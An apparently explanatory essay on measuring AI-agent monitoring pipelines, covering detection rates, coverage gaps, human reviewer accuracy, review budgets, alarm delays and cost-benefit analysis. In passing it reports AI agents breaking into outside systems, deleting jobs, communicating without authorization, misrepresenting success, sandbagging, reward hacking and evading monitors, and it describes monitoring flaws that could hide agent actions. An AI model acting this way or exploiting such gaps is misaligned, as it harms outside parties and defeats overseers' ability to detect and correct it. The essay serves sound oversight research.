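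Another method compares two detectors that look for the same harm independently. Suppose an investigation of network logs uncovers 20 harmful sessions, and the monitor had flagged 18 of them. If the logs are as likely to reveal sessions the monitor missed as sessions it caught, the 20 are a fair sample of all harm, and the monitor's detection rate is about 18/20, or 90%. The total number of harmful sessions follows from the same figures:

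total harmful = (found by monitor × found by logs) / found by both

The monitor found 90, so the estimated total is 90 × 20 / 18 = 100. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones are in a second catch. The 95% interval for 18 out of 20 is 68% to 99%.

The estimated detection rate is too high if both detectors tend to find the same cases. Suppose there are 200 harmful transcripts, half blatant and half subtle, and the monitor flags 90 of the blatant ones and 30 of the subtle ones, a detection rate of 60%. If the other detector finds 20 transcripts, all blatant, the monitor will have flagged about 18 of them. The estimated detection rate is again 90%, and the estimated total is 133 instead of 200. If the detectors specialize in different kinds of harm, the estimated detection rate is too low because they find few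 of the same cases.

### Staff reports as a reference standard

OpenAI's claim that its monitor flagged everything its employees had reported is a comparison of this kind. If employees catch only obvious misbehaviour, as GovAI suspects, the result shows only that the monitor catches obvious misbehaviour too. Even that conclusion depends on the number of reports, since flagging ten out of ten would be compatible with a detection rate as low as 74%.

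Evidence from Anthropic supports GovAI's objection. Its pipeline found several instances of dishonesty by Mythos Preview that Anthropic says had not otherwise come to light, so staff reports would have been an incomplete reference standard. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI as reporting that its monitors outperform employees' reports. If so, OpenAI has a good reason to run them, but a monitor can find more than staff do and still miss most of the harm.

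Employees may also see something and not report it. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, says OpenAI acknowledged that one of its teams observed unauthorized communication by its models in late May 2026, but that nobody escalated its significance. According to Charnock and colleagues, the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in. An event that neither the staff nor the monitor reports does not affect a comparison between them, so the monitor's score remains 100%.

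Staff reports are most valuable when they reveal harm that the monitor never flagged. According to ai.rud.is, agents working outside Anthropic's monitoring deleted a large number of jobs on a computing cluster, and the company learned about the agents from the deletion. One such case proves that misses occur but cannot show how many there are, because an agent that quietly falsified a result would leave no missing jobs for anyone to notice.

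### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

Known incidents can test a search as well as a monitor. Anthropic's first search for agents that had broken into outside systems covered roughly 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents. The company had used an AI agent to identify transcripts that might involve internet access, but the agent overlooked a set. Anthropic discovered this set in August 2026 while assembling transcripts for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. The search had missed one of the four incidents now known because of an error in selecting transcripts, rather than a failure to recognize harm in them.

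Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. Software first filtered the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, leaving 9.2 million (1.9%) for Claude to review. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding four out of four incidents is weak evidence of a high detection rate. A search that detected only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05), so even if the four were independent, the result would support only a detection rate above 47% at 95% confidence. One incident consisted of four runs, so counting runs instead of incidents would give a total of seven and raise the lower limit to 65%. But those four runs all attacked the same target, so they may not be independent.

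The four incidents are also not independent, because they all came from the same partner's misconfigured exercises. A search that can find one of them can probably find the rest. If they count as one case, the lower limit falls to 5%. Anthropic also knew about all four when it designed the wider search, so it was very unlikely to choose a method that would miss them.

The way the search worked is better evidence. An agent can hardly attack an outside system without some address appearing in the transcript, so the first stage probably sent most such attacks to the second. It is less certain how well the second stage worked, because Claude had to recognize the harm. Claude did identify the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic's offline monitors would have missed. But neither argument applies to sabotage inside the company's own systems, which might involve no public address and so never reach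 the second stage.

A random sample could not show how many incidents remain undetected. If reviewers read 3,000 of the 472 million transcripts that the first stage set aside and found nothing, up to about 472,000 harmful ones could still be among them. An independent detector, such as records of network traffic, would be more useful because it would not depend on Claude's reading of a transcript. The Office of Rep. Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone had noticed unexpected outbound traffic from the evaluation environments before 23 July. METR has also agreed to investigate the incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the period in which they occurred.

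### When estimates expire

A measured detection rate applies only to the combination of agent, monitor, threshold and traffic it was measured on. If any of these changes, the estimate may no longer hold.

An unchanged monitor can become less effective when the agent it monitors switches to a new model. Charnock and colleagues cite METR's finding that access to an agent's reasoning raised monitors' average detection rate from 52% to 80%. They also report that OpenAI's Astra is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning. A detection rate measured on GPT-5.6 could therefore be too high for Astra, whose transcripts may contain less reasoning for the monitor to read.

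Changes in what users do matter as much. Anthropic trained a model to misbehave under certain conditions and found that its current internal usage did not trigger the behaviour, but noted that a new tool could change that. The mix of harms can also shift. In the payment-fraud benchmark by Srivastava and Paul, the detectors flagged every session in which a seller profited from an agent's repeated payments, but only 3% of those in which a seller overcharged. If nine-tenths of fraud were of the first kind, the detectors would catch about 90% of it. If fraudsters switched so that nine-tenths was overcharging, the detectors would catch about 13%. With around 30 sessions of each kind, the individual rates are uncertain by up to 19 percentage points, far too little to close that gap.

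Companies also change the monitoring itself. Anthropic regularly updates the filters that follow its monitors' flags without measuring how the updates affect the amount of harm that gets through. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that offline monitoring was later extended to most other internal use of its frontier agents, so the error rates Anthropic published in April cover a narrower range of traffic than the extended monitoring does.

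A change of threshold is easier to handle. If the company has kept the scores and sampling weights, it can apply the new threshold to the transcripts its reviewers have already read and recalculate the detection rate. But the threshold can also rise without anyone deciding to change it. If traffic doubles and reviewers can still read only the 1,089 highest-scoring transcripts, the share of transcripts reviewed falls from 1.09% to 0.54%. In the running example, the detection rate would then drop to between 60% and 90%.

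When several things change at once, it is hard to tell which one made an estimate wrong. Gulati and Wunder trained error detectors on one set of mathematics problems and tested them on another. These detectors all ranked errors less well than detectors trained on the second set. However, the models' numerical precision and the permitted length of their answers had also changed, so the new problems may not have been the only cause. Gulati and Wunder advise revalidating a detector after any change to the model, the data or the way the model runs.

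Planting the same known cases every week can quickly reveal that the monitor has changed, but not that real misbehaviour has. Random samples of unflagged transcripts can reveal both, but more slowly. A company that reads 300 a week needs ten weeks to reach 3,000, and if it replaces its agent model after the fifth week, only 1,500 come from the new model. Even if all 1,500 are harmless, the upper limit on the harmful share of the new model's unflagged transcripts is 0.2%, and the detection rate could be as low as 31%.

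## Coverage, filtering and human review after the alarm

A monitor prevents harm only if it covers the activity, later filters keep its flag, a reviewer recognizes the harm and escalates it, and someone acts in time. A company can miss harmful sessions at each of these steps, so it catches a smaller share of them than its monitor's detection rate suggests.

### Multiplying the rates

Suppose a company's agents produce 100 harmful transcripts, and its monitor has the 90% detection rate of the running example. The other rates in this table are invented.

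| Stage | Share that passes | Harmful transcripts left |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor reads the transcript | 80% | 80 |
| The monitor flags it | 90% | 72 |
| Later filters keep the flag | 70% | 50 |
| A reviewer escalates it | 60% | 30 |

The end-to-end detection rate is 80% × 90% × 70% × 60%, or about 30%. If half of the escalated cases arrive too late to prevent the damage, the company prevents only about 15% of the harm.

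A perfect monitor would raise the end-to-end rate from 30% to just 34%. If reviewers escalated 90% of the harmful cases they saw, instead of 60%, the rate would rise to 45%. A company that measures only its monitor could easily spend its effort on the stage where improvement would help least.

Each stage's rate has to be measured on the cases that pass the stage before it. Suppose half of the harmful transcripts are blatant and half subtle, and every stage after coverage catches more of the blatant ones.

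| | Blatant | Subtle | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read by the monitor | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Flagged | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Kept by filters | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Escalated | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| End to end | 65% | 10% | 37% |

A company that tested each stage separately on an equal mix of blatant and subtle cases would multiply the four rates in the last column and estimate that 30% of harmful transcripts are escalated. The true figure is 37%, because the monitor and filters have already removed many of the subtle cases before review. About 69% of the harmful transcripts that reach reviewers are blatant, so reviewers escalate 72% of them rather than the 60% found in the separate test. Only 10% of the subtle harm is escalated, however.

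Coverage can cause an error in the other direction. If half of the harm occurs in the fifth of activity that the monitor doesn't read, the first rate in the chain is 50%, not 80%, and the product falls to 19%.

A company can avoid the multiplication by planting known harmful transcripts at the start of the pipeline and counting how many of them reviewers escalate, since the same cases pass through every stage. Anthropic planted five transcripts, four of which survived filtering, but did not measure whether reviewers would have escalated them. Planting also does not measure coverage, because the company puts the transcripts where it knows the monitor will read them.

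### GovAI's five disclosures

GovAI argues that outsiders cannot assess the overall effectiveness of offline monitoring from what Anthropic and OpenAI publish, and it knows of no other company that has published anything on the subject. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those transcripts get through the later filters to a person. OpenAI publishes only its comparison with employees' reports. GovAI recommends that companies do five things:

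1. Report the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment.
2. Report the share of synthetic attack transcripts that the pipeline sends to human review.
3. Report the share of those that reviewers escalate.
4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, without which the second and third figures mean little.

In the worked example, the company would report 80% coverage, 63% sent to review and 60% escalated, and anyone could multiply these to get 30%. The 63% is the monitor's rate multiplied by the filters' rate (90% × 70%). The combined figure is enough for an outsider, but the company's engineers need the two rates separately to know which to fix.

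None of the five figures is a false-positive rate. A company could raise its second figure by sending nearly everything to review. Its reviewers might then do well on a short test batch but fall far behind on the real queue. The number of flags per reviewer would show whether that was happening.

Anthropic says it has extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, but "most" could mean 55% or 99%, and the statement doesn't break coverage down by type of deployment.

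### Activity the monitor never reads

OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it was not running them on the cybersecurity evaluations in which the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 began. The monitors' end-to-end detection rate for those evaluations was therefore zero, however well they performed elsewhere.

OpenAI's monitors would have had plenty of material to analyze. METR (2026), which investigated the incident, worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted to a message board. The incident doesn't show whether the monitors would have caught the attack, because they had no chance to. They might have missed it, since an agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor, as it did in the Mythos 5 incident.

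Average coverage can hide this kind of gap. Suppose a company monitors all of its 950,000 coding sessions and none of its 50,000 security evaluations. Its coverage is 95%. But if 80% of harmful sessions occur in the evaluations, where agents have attack tools and instructions to use them, monitoring covers only 20% of harmful sessions.

Coverage can also fail inside a deployment that the company believes it monitors. METR tested Anthropic's monitoring for three weeks in March 2026 and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examined OpenAI's system between 21 July and 11 August. They found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor, The Straits Times reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

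These findings show that coverage could have failed, but they do not show that any agent exploited the flaw. They do undermine coverage figures that count sessions with a monitor attached, since those figures would have reached 100% despite the flaw. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the fixes. Only a broad summary of their 61-page report is public, and OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from it.

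Some gaps in monitoring are deliberate. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which reconstructs a typical AI company's safeguards from public documents, notes that monitoring may exclude certain categories of code. An exclusion may be reasonable when the company makes it, but as agents take on new work, a category that was harmless may come to contain something important.

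### How well reviewers recognize harm

Human review is often the final check, so its error rates matter as much as the monitor's. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, tested whether people can recognize sabotage when they have nearly the whole record of the work. One expert researcher, standing in for a misaligned AI, ran 10 new AI safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions intended to reach a wrong main conclusion. Sabotage could mean planting a bug, choosing a poor training method or leaving out results.

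Twenty-five auditors with varying experience carried out 104 audits. They knew that each record had an even chance of being sabotaged. They had the final report, the code, a log of file changes and commands, and two audits by Claude Opus 4.8. They could consult other AI agents and run new experiments with unlimited computing power. They had 90 minutes of active work for each audit, and at 30, 60 and 90 minutes they estimated the likelihood of sabotage.

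After 90 minutes, the auditors' median estimate of the probability of sabotage was 54% for sabotaged records and 40% for honest ones. Flagging every record with an estimate of 54% or more would catch 51% of the sabotaged records and wrongly flag 31% of the honest ones. Lowering the threshold to 30% would catch 82% of the sabotaged records but wrongly flag 73% of the honest ones. The area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing, was 0.51 after 30 minutes, 0.56 after 60 and 0.59 after 90. The 95% interval for the final figure is 0.37 to 0.77, so the auditors may have done no better than chance, and the extra hour may not have helped them.

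Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of research were sabotaged, only about 1.6% of the auditors' flags would be correct. Picking projects at random would do nearly as well, at 1%.

Reviewers with these error rates would be a poor second stage for the running example. Among the 1,089 flagged transcripts, they would escalate 46 of the 90 harmful ones and about 310 of the 999 harmless ones. Precision would rise from 8.3% to 13%, but the detection rate would fall from 90% to 46%.

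The auditors also had trouble identifying specific flaws, which is necessary for repairing the research. The sabotaged records contained 33 flaws. On average, auditors fully identified a flaw 17% of the time, and 16 of the flaws were not even partly identified by any auditor. In one record, four of five auditors exactly identified one of the three major flaws, but none of the five noticed the other two. A reviewer may therefore escalate a case for the right reason and still miss most of its flaws.

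The 51% should not be used as the reviewer's rate in every pipeline. One person devised all the sabotage, already knowing the honest results, and a badly designed experiment is harder to recognize than a deleted database. But most reviewers will have much less than 90 minutes per transcript, and they will know from experience that nearly every flag is false. The study is good evidence against assuming that a human reviewer will catch everything that reaches them, at least for subtle sabotage of research.

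People may also notice something and not escalate it, as the congressional letter to Anthropic says happened at OpenAI in May 2026.

AI reviewers may do somewhat better than people, though the intervals for their advantage include zero. On the same records, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had areas under the curve of 0.74 and 0.73, although they could not run experiments. An earlier study, Redwood Research's *Research sabotage in ML codebases*, found a best area of 0.77, for Gemini 3.1 Pro when it was allowed to run experiments. Shenoy and colleagues chose new experiments partly because a model may recognize published work from its training data and know what the results should be, which would make an AI auditor look better at auditing than it is.

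A second auditor helps because different auditors notice different flaws. When Shenoy and colleagues gave half credit for partial answers, a single human audit scored 22% on average, and the better answer from two audits scored 34%. Each record had three to six audits, and pooling them all raised the score to 47%. These figures assume that someone can tell the correct diagnoses from the wrong ones, which is much of the difficulty.

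### Review budgets

People can read only a small part of what agents produce. After the Hugging Face break-in, some of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026). METR handed much of the reading to AI agents, and OpenAI had to raise its limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute for this one incident. In routine monitoring, the review budget, or the number of cases reviewers can examine, effectively sets the monitor's threshold.

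The share of cases reviewed, multiplied by precision, gives the harmful cases found as a share of all cases. Dividing by the base rate turns this into a detection rate:

detection rate = review share × precision / base rate

In the running example, a review share of 1.089% times a precision of 8.3%, divided by a base rate of 0.1%, gives a detection rate of 90%. Since precision cannot exceed 100%, the detection rate cannot exceed the review share divided by the base rate. This limit matters when a problem is more common than the review share. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding agent sessions, and of monitor evasion in around another 2%. Reviewers who could read 1% of such sessions would miss at least half of the severe cases of either problem, even if every session they read contained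 one.

Achieving a published detection rate may also require reviewing more flags than a company can handle. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 agent transcripts, some of which show reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of these cases when they could read the agents' reasoning. Among 100,000 mostly harmless transcripts, that rate would produce about 5,000 false alarms. A team that can read only 1,089 flags would have to raise the threshold and would then catch a smaller share of cases than the published rate.

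Srivastava and Paul tested their payment-fraud detectors at four budgets to measure how detection changes with the budget. The budget is the largest share of honest sessions that the detectors may flag in the data used to set their thresholds.

| Review budget | Share of fraud and other misconduct detected |
|---|---|
| 1% | 26% |
| 5% | 44% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 20% | 69% |

The first percentage point of review budget raises detection by 26 points, and the next four add 18. Going from 5% to 10% adds nothing, probably because many sessions share the same score and the threshold cannot move until the budget covers all of them. A company that staffed for a 10% budget would set aside twice as many reviewer hours as at 5% and catch no more fraud. It would have to measure detection at more than one budget to find this out.

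The false-alarm budget has to cover the whole set of detectors, even if separate teams run them. When Srivastava and Paul allowed each of seven detectors to flag 10% of honest sessions, the detectors together sent 47% of all honest sessions to review, close to the 52% expected if their errors were fully independent.

Detectors that flag the same share of sessions can differ greatly in how many failures they catch. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied simulated customer-service agents that claimed to have completed a task, such as issuing a refund, when the database showed they had not. A small classifier trained on word patterns flagged 10% of sessions and caught 72% of the false claims, with a precision of 50%. The best language-model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, caught 13% at the same flag rate, with a precision of 58%.

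Those two detection rates cannot come from equally difficult tests, because if both methods flagged 10% of the same sessions, the one with the higher precision would also catch more false claims. Advani's figures and the formula above imply that false claims made up about 7% of the classifier's test cases and about 45% of the judge's. With a 45% base rate, even a perfect judge could catch only 22% of false claims by flagging 10% of sessions.

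The classifier still performs better after allowing for this. Based on the same figures, it flagged about 5% of the sessions without a false claim and 72% of those with one. The judge flagged about 8% and 13% respectively, which is little better than chance, so testing it at the easier base rate would probably have added only a few points. Advani attributes the judge's weakness to its reliance on confident closing language and other surface signs of completion.

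However, the classifier's advantage depends on training it on similar tasks. Its area under the curve was about 0.83 on new tasks of the kinds it had trained on, but about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline sessions and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. A company would need labelled examples from its own traffic before letting such a classifier decide what reviewers see.

### Alert fatigue

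Reviewers who see many false alarms may begin to dismiss flags without reading them properly. If this alert fatigue is strong, reviewers can catch fewer harmful items when the monitor flags more. At the middle threshold in the running example, reviewers receive 1,089 flags, 90 of them harmful. If they escalate 60% of the harmful ones, they catch 54. The low threshold sends them 5,092 flags, 97 of them harmful. If the extra false alarms reduce the share of harmful flags they escalate from 60% to below about 56%, they will catch fewer than 54, despite receiving nearly five times as many flags.

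In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, hired testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, which shows how unreliable routine approval is. The result is also some measured evidence that people stop paying attention to requests that are nearly always harmless. But Anthropic did not report varying the number of requests the testers saw, and some testers may have approved a dangerous command because they didn't understand it or because the computer wasn't theirs. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how much of the failure comes from fatigue.

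The auditors in Shenoy and colleagues' study had little chance to tire of false alarms. None audited more than ten records, about half of the records were sabotaged, and the auditors learned the correct answer after each one. They still did badly, so reducing false alarms alone would not make reviewers reliable at this task.

An organization can also respond to overload by ignoring a whole category of alerts, as Oakland's police did with stolen plates.

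To measure fatigue directly, a company could randomly assign reviewers to queues with few or many false alarms, plant the same harmful transcripts in each, and compare how many they escalate. Reliably distinguishing an escalation rate of 60% from one of 50% requires nearly 400 planted cases in each group. If reviewers received 50 cases a week in total and one in ten was planted, the experiment would last about three years. A separate exercise would be faster, but reviewers who know they are in one may pay closer attention.

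### Acting in time

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes a pipeline in which flagged cases can take half an hour to reach a person, and notes that delays like this can make an otherwise valid response ineffective. How much the delay matters depends on the harm. An agent can delete a database in seconds, and half an hour is probably enough time to copy a file of passwords to an outside server. A falsified research result does harm only when somebody relies on it, perhaps weeks later, so a slow review can still prevent the harm. A company therefore needs a separate delay figure for each kind of harm, because an average would combine cases where half an hour is soon enough with cases where it is too late.

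The measured delay also depends on which event it is measured from. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity evaluation 122 times between 25 and 28 July 2026, and in ten of the runs an agent acted against real targets on the internet. Shivam (2026), in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*, reports that AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. Measured from the first harmful action instead of from discovery, the response could have taken up to three days. GovAI's fourth disclosure rightly measures from the start of the attack, because an agent can do harm before anyone notices.

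A blocking monitor removes most of this delay. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026) describes classifiers that Anthropic has added to its evaluations to detect an agent trying to escape or reaching the internet unexpectedly. They block the action before it takes effect, end the task and alert a person. Blocking suits evaluations because a false alarm only interrupts a test. The person reviews the case after the action is blocked, so a slow or mistaken review does not affect whether it succeeds, although the classifier can still miss an action.

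When a person has to intervene, someone needs the authority to do so. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* found that published safety documents mention the power to pause, restrict or reroute AI systems without naming who holds it. Companies may have assigned that power internally without saying so publicly. They could check by running a drill in which they plant a serious case outside working hours and time how long someone takes to stop the agent.

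## Weighing costs against benefits

A monitoring pipeline that catches harm in time can still cost more than it saves. In the running example, people read 999 harmless transcripts to find 90 harmful ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much each review costs and how much damage each catch prevents, and neither figure can be calculated from the monitor's error rates.

### What belongs in the account

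| Item | Grows with | Who mostly bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Transcripts the monitor reads | The company |
| Review time | Flags | The company |
| Delay | Actions held until the monitor has checked them | Users |
| Wrong blocks | False alarms that stop someone's work | Users, and the company if they leave |
| Loss of privacy | Transcripts read, including harmless ones | Users and employees |
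| False accusation | False alarms that lead to a ban or an investigation | The person accused |
| Loss prevented (the benefit) | Correct flags that somebody acts on in time | Whoever would have suffered the harm |

A company pays for the computing and review that monitoring requires, so it will probably count those costs. Most of the other costs fall on users and employees, so a company that counts only its own spending will tend to flag too much. But outsiders also receive much of the benefit, so an AI company that counts only its own losses may spend too little on monitoring. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, the victim was another company.

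Privacy is hard to price, so a company can report how many harmless transcripts its staff read (999 in the running example) beside the financial total instead of inventing a dollar figure.

### When a case is worth reviewing

A review costs the same whether or not the transcript is harmful. It saves something only if the transcript is harmful and the review leads someone to prevent the damage. A case is therefore worth reviewing when the expected saving exceeds the cost, which gives the flagging rule:

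probability of harm > review cost / (loss × chance that review prevents it)

If a review costs $20, the harm would cost $10,000, and a review prevents it half the time, reviewing a harmful transcript is worth $5,000 on average. Reviewers should then read any transcript with more than a 0.4% chance of being harmful (20 / 5,000), even though 249 out of 250 transcripts at that threshold are harmless. If reviews came too late nine times out of ten, reviewing a harmful transcript would be worth only $1,000 and the threshold would rise to 2%, so slower responses make fewer flags worth reading.

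Medical statisticians write the rule in terms of profit and loss. According to *Decision curve analysis revisited*, a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds L / (L + P), where L is the loss from treating a healthy person and P is the profit from treating a sick one. For transcript review, L is the $20 lost by reviewing a harmless transcript, and P is the $4,980 gained by reviewing a harmful one, after the cost of the review. The cut-off is again 20 / 5,000, or 0.4%.

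This version is useful when a false alarm itself causes harm. Suppose a company suspends accounts automatically, a wrongful suspension costs the user $500, and a correct one prevents $5,000 of damage. Suspension is then justified only if precision exceeds 500 / 5,500, or 9.1%. The running example's precision is 8.3%, so suspending every flagged account would cause about $499,500 of harm to prevent $450,000 of damage. Reviewing each flag for $20 would still be well worth the cost.

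To apply the rule case by case, a company needs probabilities, and a monitor's scores may not be probabilities. A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of harm only if about 90% of the transcripts with that score are harmful. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) give the example of dividing every patient's predicted risk of cancer by ten. The area under the ROC curve stays the same because the patients stay in the same order, but a man with a 40% risk would hear that it was 4% and might refuse a biopsy he needs.

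### Average and marginal cost

At $20 a review, reading the running example's 1,089 flags costs $21,780, or $242 for each of the 90 harmful transcripts caught. To decide whether to lower the threshold and catch more, the company needs the marginal cost, which is the extra spending divided by the extra catches, rather than this average.

| Threshold | Flags | Review cost | Harmful transcripts caught | Average cost per catch | Cost of each extra catch |
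|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 160 | $3,200 | 60 | $53 | $53 |
| Middle | 1,089 | $21,780 | 90 | $242 | $619 |
| Low | 5,092 | $101,840 | 97 | $1,050 | $11,437 |

If a catch is worth $5,000, the company should stop at the middle threshold. Moving to the low threshold adds 4,003 flags but only seven catches, at $11,437 each. The extra flags have a precision of 0.17%, below the 0.4% needed to cover the cost of review. The low threshold's overall figures, $1,050 per catch and 1.9% precision, obscure this because they include the flags already raised at the middle threshold.

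Marginal costs are less certain than average costs because they depend on a small difference between two counts. If the low threshold caught 95 harmful transcripts instead of 97, the average cost per catch would hardly change, but each extra catch would cost about $16,000. A company would need a large test to tell 95% detection from 97%.

Reading everything would catch the last three harmful transcripts, at about $633,000 each.

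### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, combined a test's catches and false alarms into one number, its net benefit:

net benefit = base rate × detection rate − (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate × w

Here w is the odds at the threshold probability, the lowest probability of harm at which someone would act. Multiplying the number of false alarms by w converts them into an equivalent number of catches. At a threshold probability of 0.4%, the odds are 1 to 249, so 249 false alarms cancel out one catch. The running example's 90 catches and 999 false alarms per 100,000 transcripts give a net benefit of 90 − 999/249, or about 86 catches. The monitor is as valuable as one that found 86 harmful transcripts and raised no false alarms.

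Vickers and colleagues explain the method with prostate biopsies. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold probability of 10%, so nine unnecessary biopsies cancel out one cancer found. In their hypothetical group, 10% of men have such a cancer, and a test detects 40% of the cancers with a false-positive rate of 10%. Among 100 men, it finds four cancers and causes nine unnecessary biopsies, for a net benefit of three. Biopsying everyone finds all ten cancers but causes 90 unnecessary biopsies, for a net benefit of zero.

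People disagree about how bad a miss is, so Vickers and Elkin plot net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities as a decision curve. The table shows three points from such curves for the running example, with net benefit in catches per 100,000 transcripts.

| Value of a catch | Threshold probability | High threshold | Middle threshold | Low threshold | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
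| $400 | 5% | 55 | 37 | −166 | −5,158 |
| $5,000 | 0.4% | 60 | 86 | 77 | −301 |
| $20,000 | 0.1% | 60 | 89 | 92 | 0 |

The middle threshold is the best of these options if a catch is worth between $619 and $11,437, the marginal costs in the previous table. Two colleagues can therefore agree on that threshold even if one values a catch at $1,000 and the other at $10,000.

A decision curve always includes two simple alternatives, acting on every case and acting on none. Leaving one out can make a monitor look better than it is. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) tested a monitor that detects when GPT-2 small, an old language model, chooses the wrong one of two names to complete a sentence. He assumed that 2% of queries produced an error, that each missed error cost $50 and that each false alarm cost $0.42. Per 1,000 queries, he put the expected cost at $8.96 with the monitor and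 $1,000 without it, a saving of 99.1%. But flagging every query would cost only about $412, because it would produce 980 false alarms at $0.42 each and miss no errors. Compared with flagging every query, the monitor saves about $403 instead of $991.

The formula leaves out the cost of running the test, which Vickers and colleagues subtract separately as "test harm". If scanning a transcript costs five cents, scanning 100,000 costs $5,000, about the value of one catch, so the net benefit at the middle threshold falls from 86 to 85. The cost of computing matters much more when the monitor is a large model reading long transcripts, or when catches are worth little.

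### No monitoring, random audits and prevention

The money for a monitor could instead pay for other ways to reduce harm. In the next table, each of the 100 harmful transcripts causes $10,000 of damage unless somebody prevents it, and a review prevents the damage half the time. In the hypothetical prevention option, the company spends $15,000 to remove its agents' permission to change live databases, which stops 60 of the 100 harmful actions.

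| Option | Spending | Harms prevented | Spending plus remaining damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | $0 | 0 | $1,000,000 |
| Random audit of 1,089 transcripts | $21,780 | 0.5 | $1,016,000 |
| Monitor at the middle threshold | $21,780 | 45 | $572,000 |
| Prevention | $15,000 | 60 | $415,000 |
| Prevention and monitor | $35,720 | 78 | $256,000 |

Using random audits to catch harm loses money here, because finding each harmful case costs about $20,000. A company may still need the audits to estimate how much harm its monitor misses, and should budget for them as a measurement expense.

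The monitor saves the company $428,000 on its own but only $159,000 after prevention, because fewer harmful transcripts remain to catch while the false alarms stay almost the same. Adding the monitor's standalone saving to that of prevention would therefore overstate their combined benefit by about $269,000. A different permission might stop only five harmful actions and obstruct a great deal of useful work, which would make monitoring the better choice. A company has to compare the options to find out, yet the US programme that looked for suspicious behaviour at airports never received a cost-benefit study.

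### Why detection is not benefit

All these calculations include the chance that detecting a problem prevents harm. Leaving out that chance and counting every detection as a benefit leads to two errors that medical researchers know well.

The first is lead-time bias. A woman might have a cancer that will kill her at 70 whatever her doctors do. If symptoms bring her to a doctor at 67, she survives for three years after diagnosis. If screening finds the cancer at 63, she survives for seven. Screening more than doubles her measured survival because it is counted from an earlier diagnosis, but she still dies at 70.

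Overdiagnosis, which means finding a disease that would never have caused any trouble, can raise survival rates without preventing any deaths. Suppose 1,000 people develop a cancer and 400 are alive five years later, a survival rate of 40%. Screening then finds another 1,000 people whose growths are so slow that they would all have lived anyway. Now 1,400 of 2,000 patients are alive after five years, a survival rate of 70%, but the same 600 people have died. The extra 1,000 patients have gained nothing and may have had unnecessary surgery.

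An AI monitor can correctly flag an action without preventing any damage. It may flag an agent's deletion of a database an hour before an engineer would have noticed, but the data is lost either way. It may also flag a command that the agent's restricted environment would have blocked anyway. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that monitors of user requests caught requests the model would refuse anyway more often than those it would answer.

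Medical researchers avoid both errors by randomly assigning people to screening or usual care, then comparing deaths among everyone in each group. They measure from when people enter the trial, not from diagnosis, so earlier diagnosis alone cannot make survival look longer. Detecting harmless cancers cannot make screening look more effective either, because it does not reduce the number of deaths.

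### The NHS-Galleri trial

Galleri, a blood test made by the company GRAIL, looks for chemical patterns that many kinds of tumour leave on DNA fragments in the blood, and predicts where in the body the cancer is. *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of a randomized trial of the test in England's National Health Service. GRAIL funded the trial and took part in its design and analysis.

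The trial enrolled 142,250 people aged 50 to 77 who were not under investigation for cancer. All were asked to give blood once a year for three years. The laboratory tested the samples from a randomly chosen half of the participants and stored the rest. Participants did not know which group they were in unless a positive result led to a referral for diagnosis. Both groups continued to receive the usual NHS screening.

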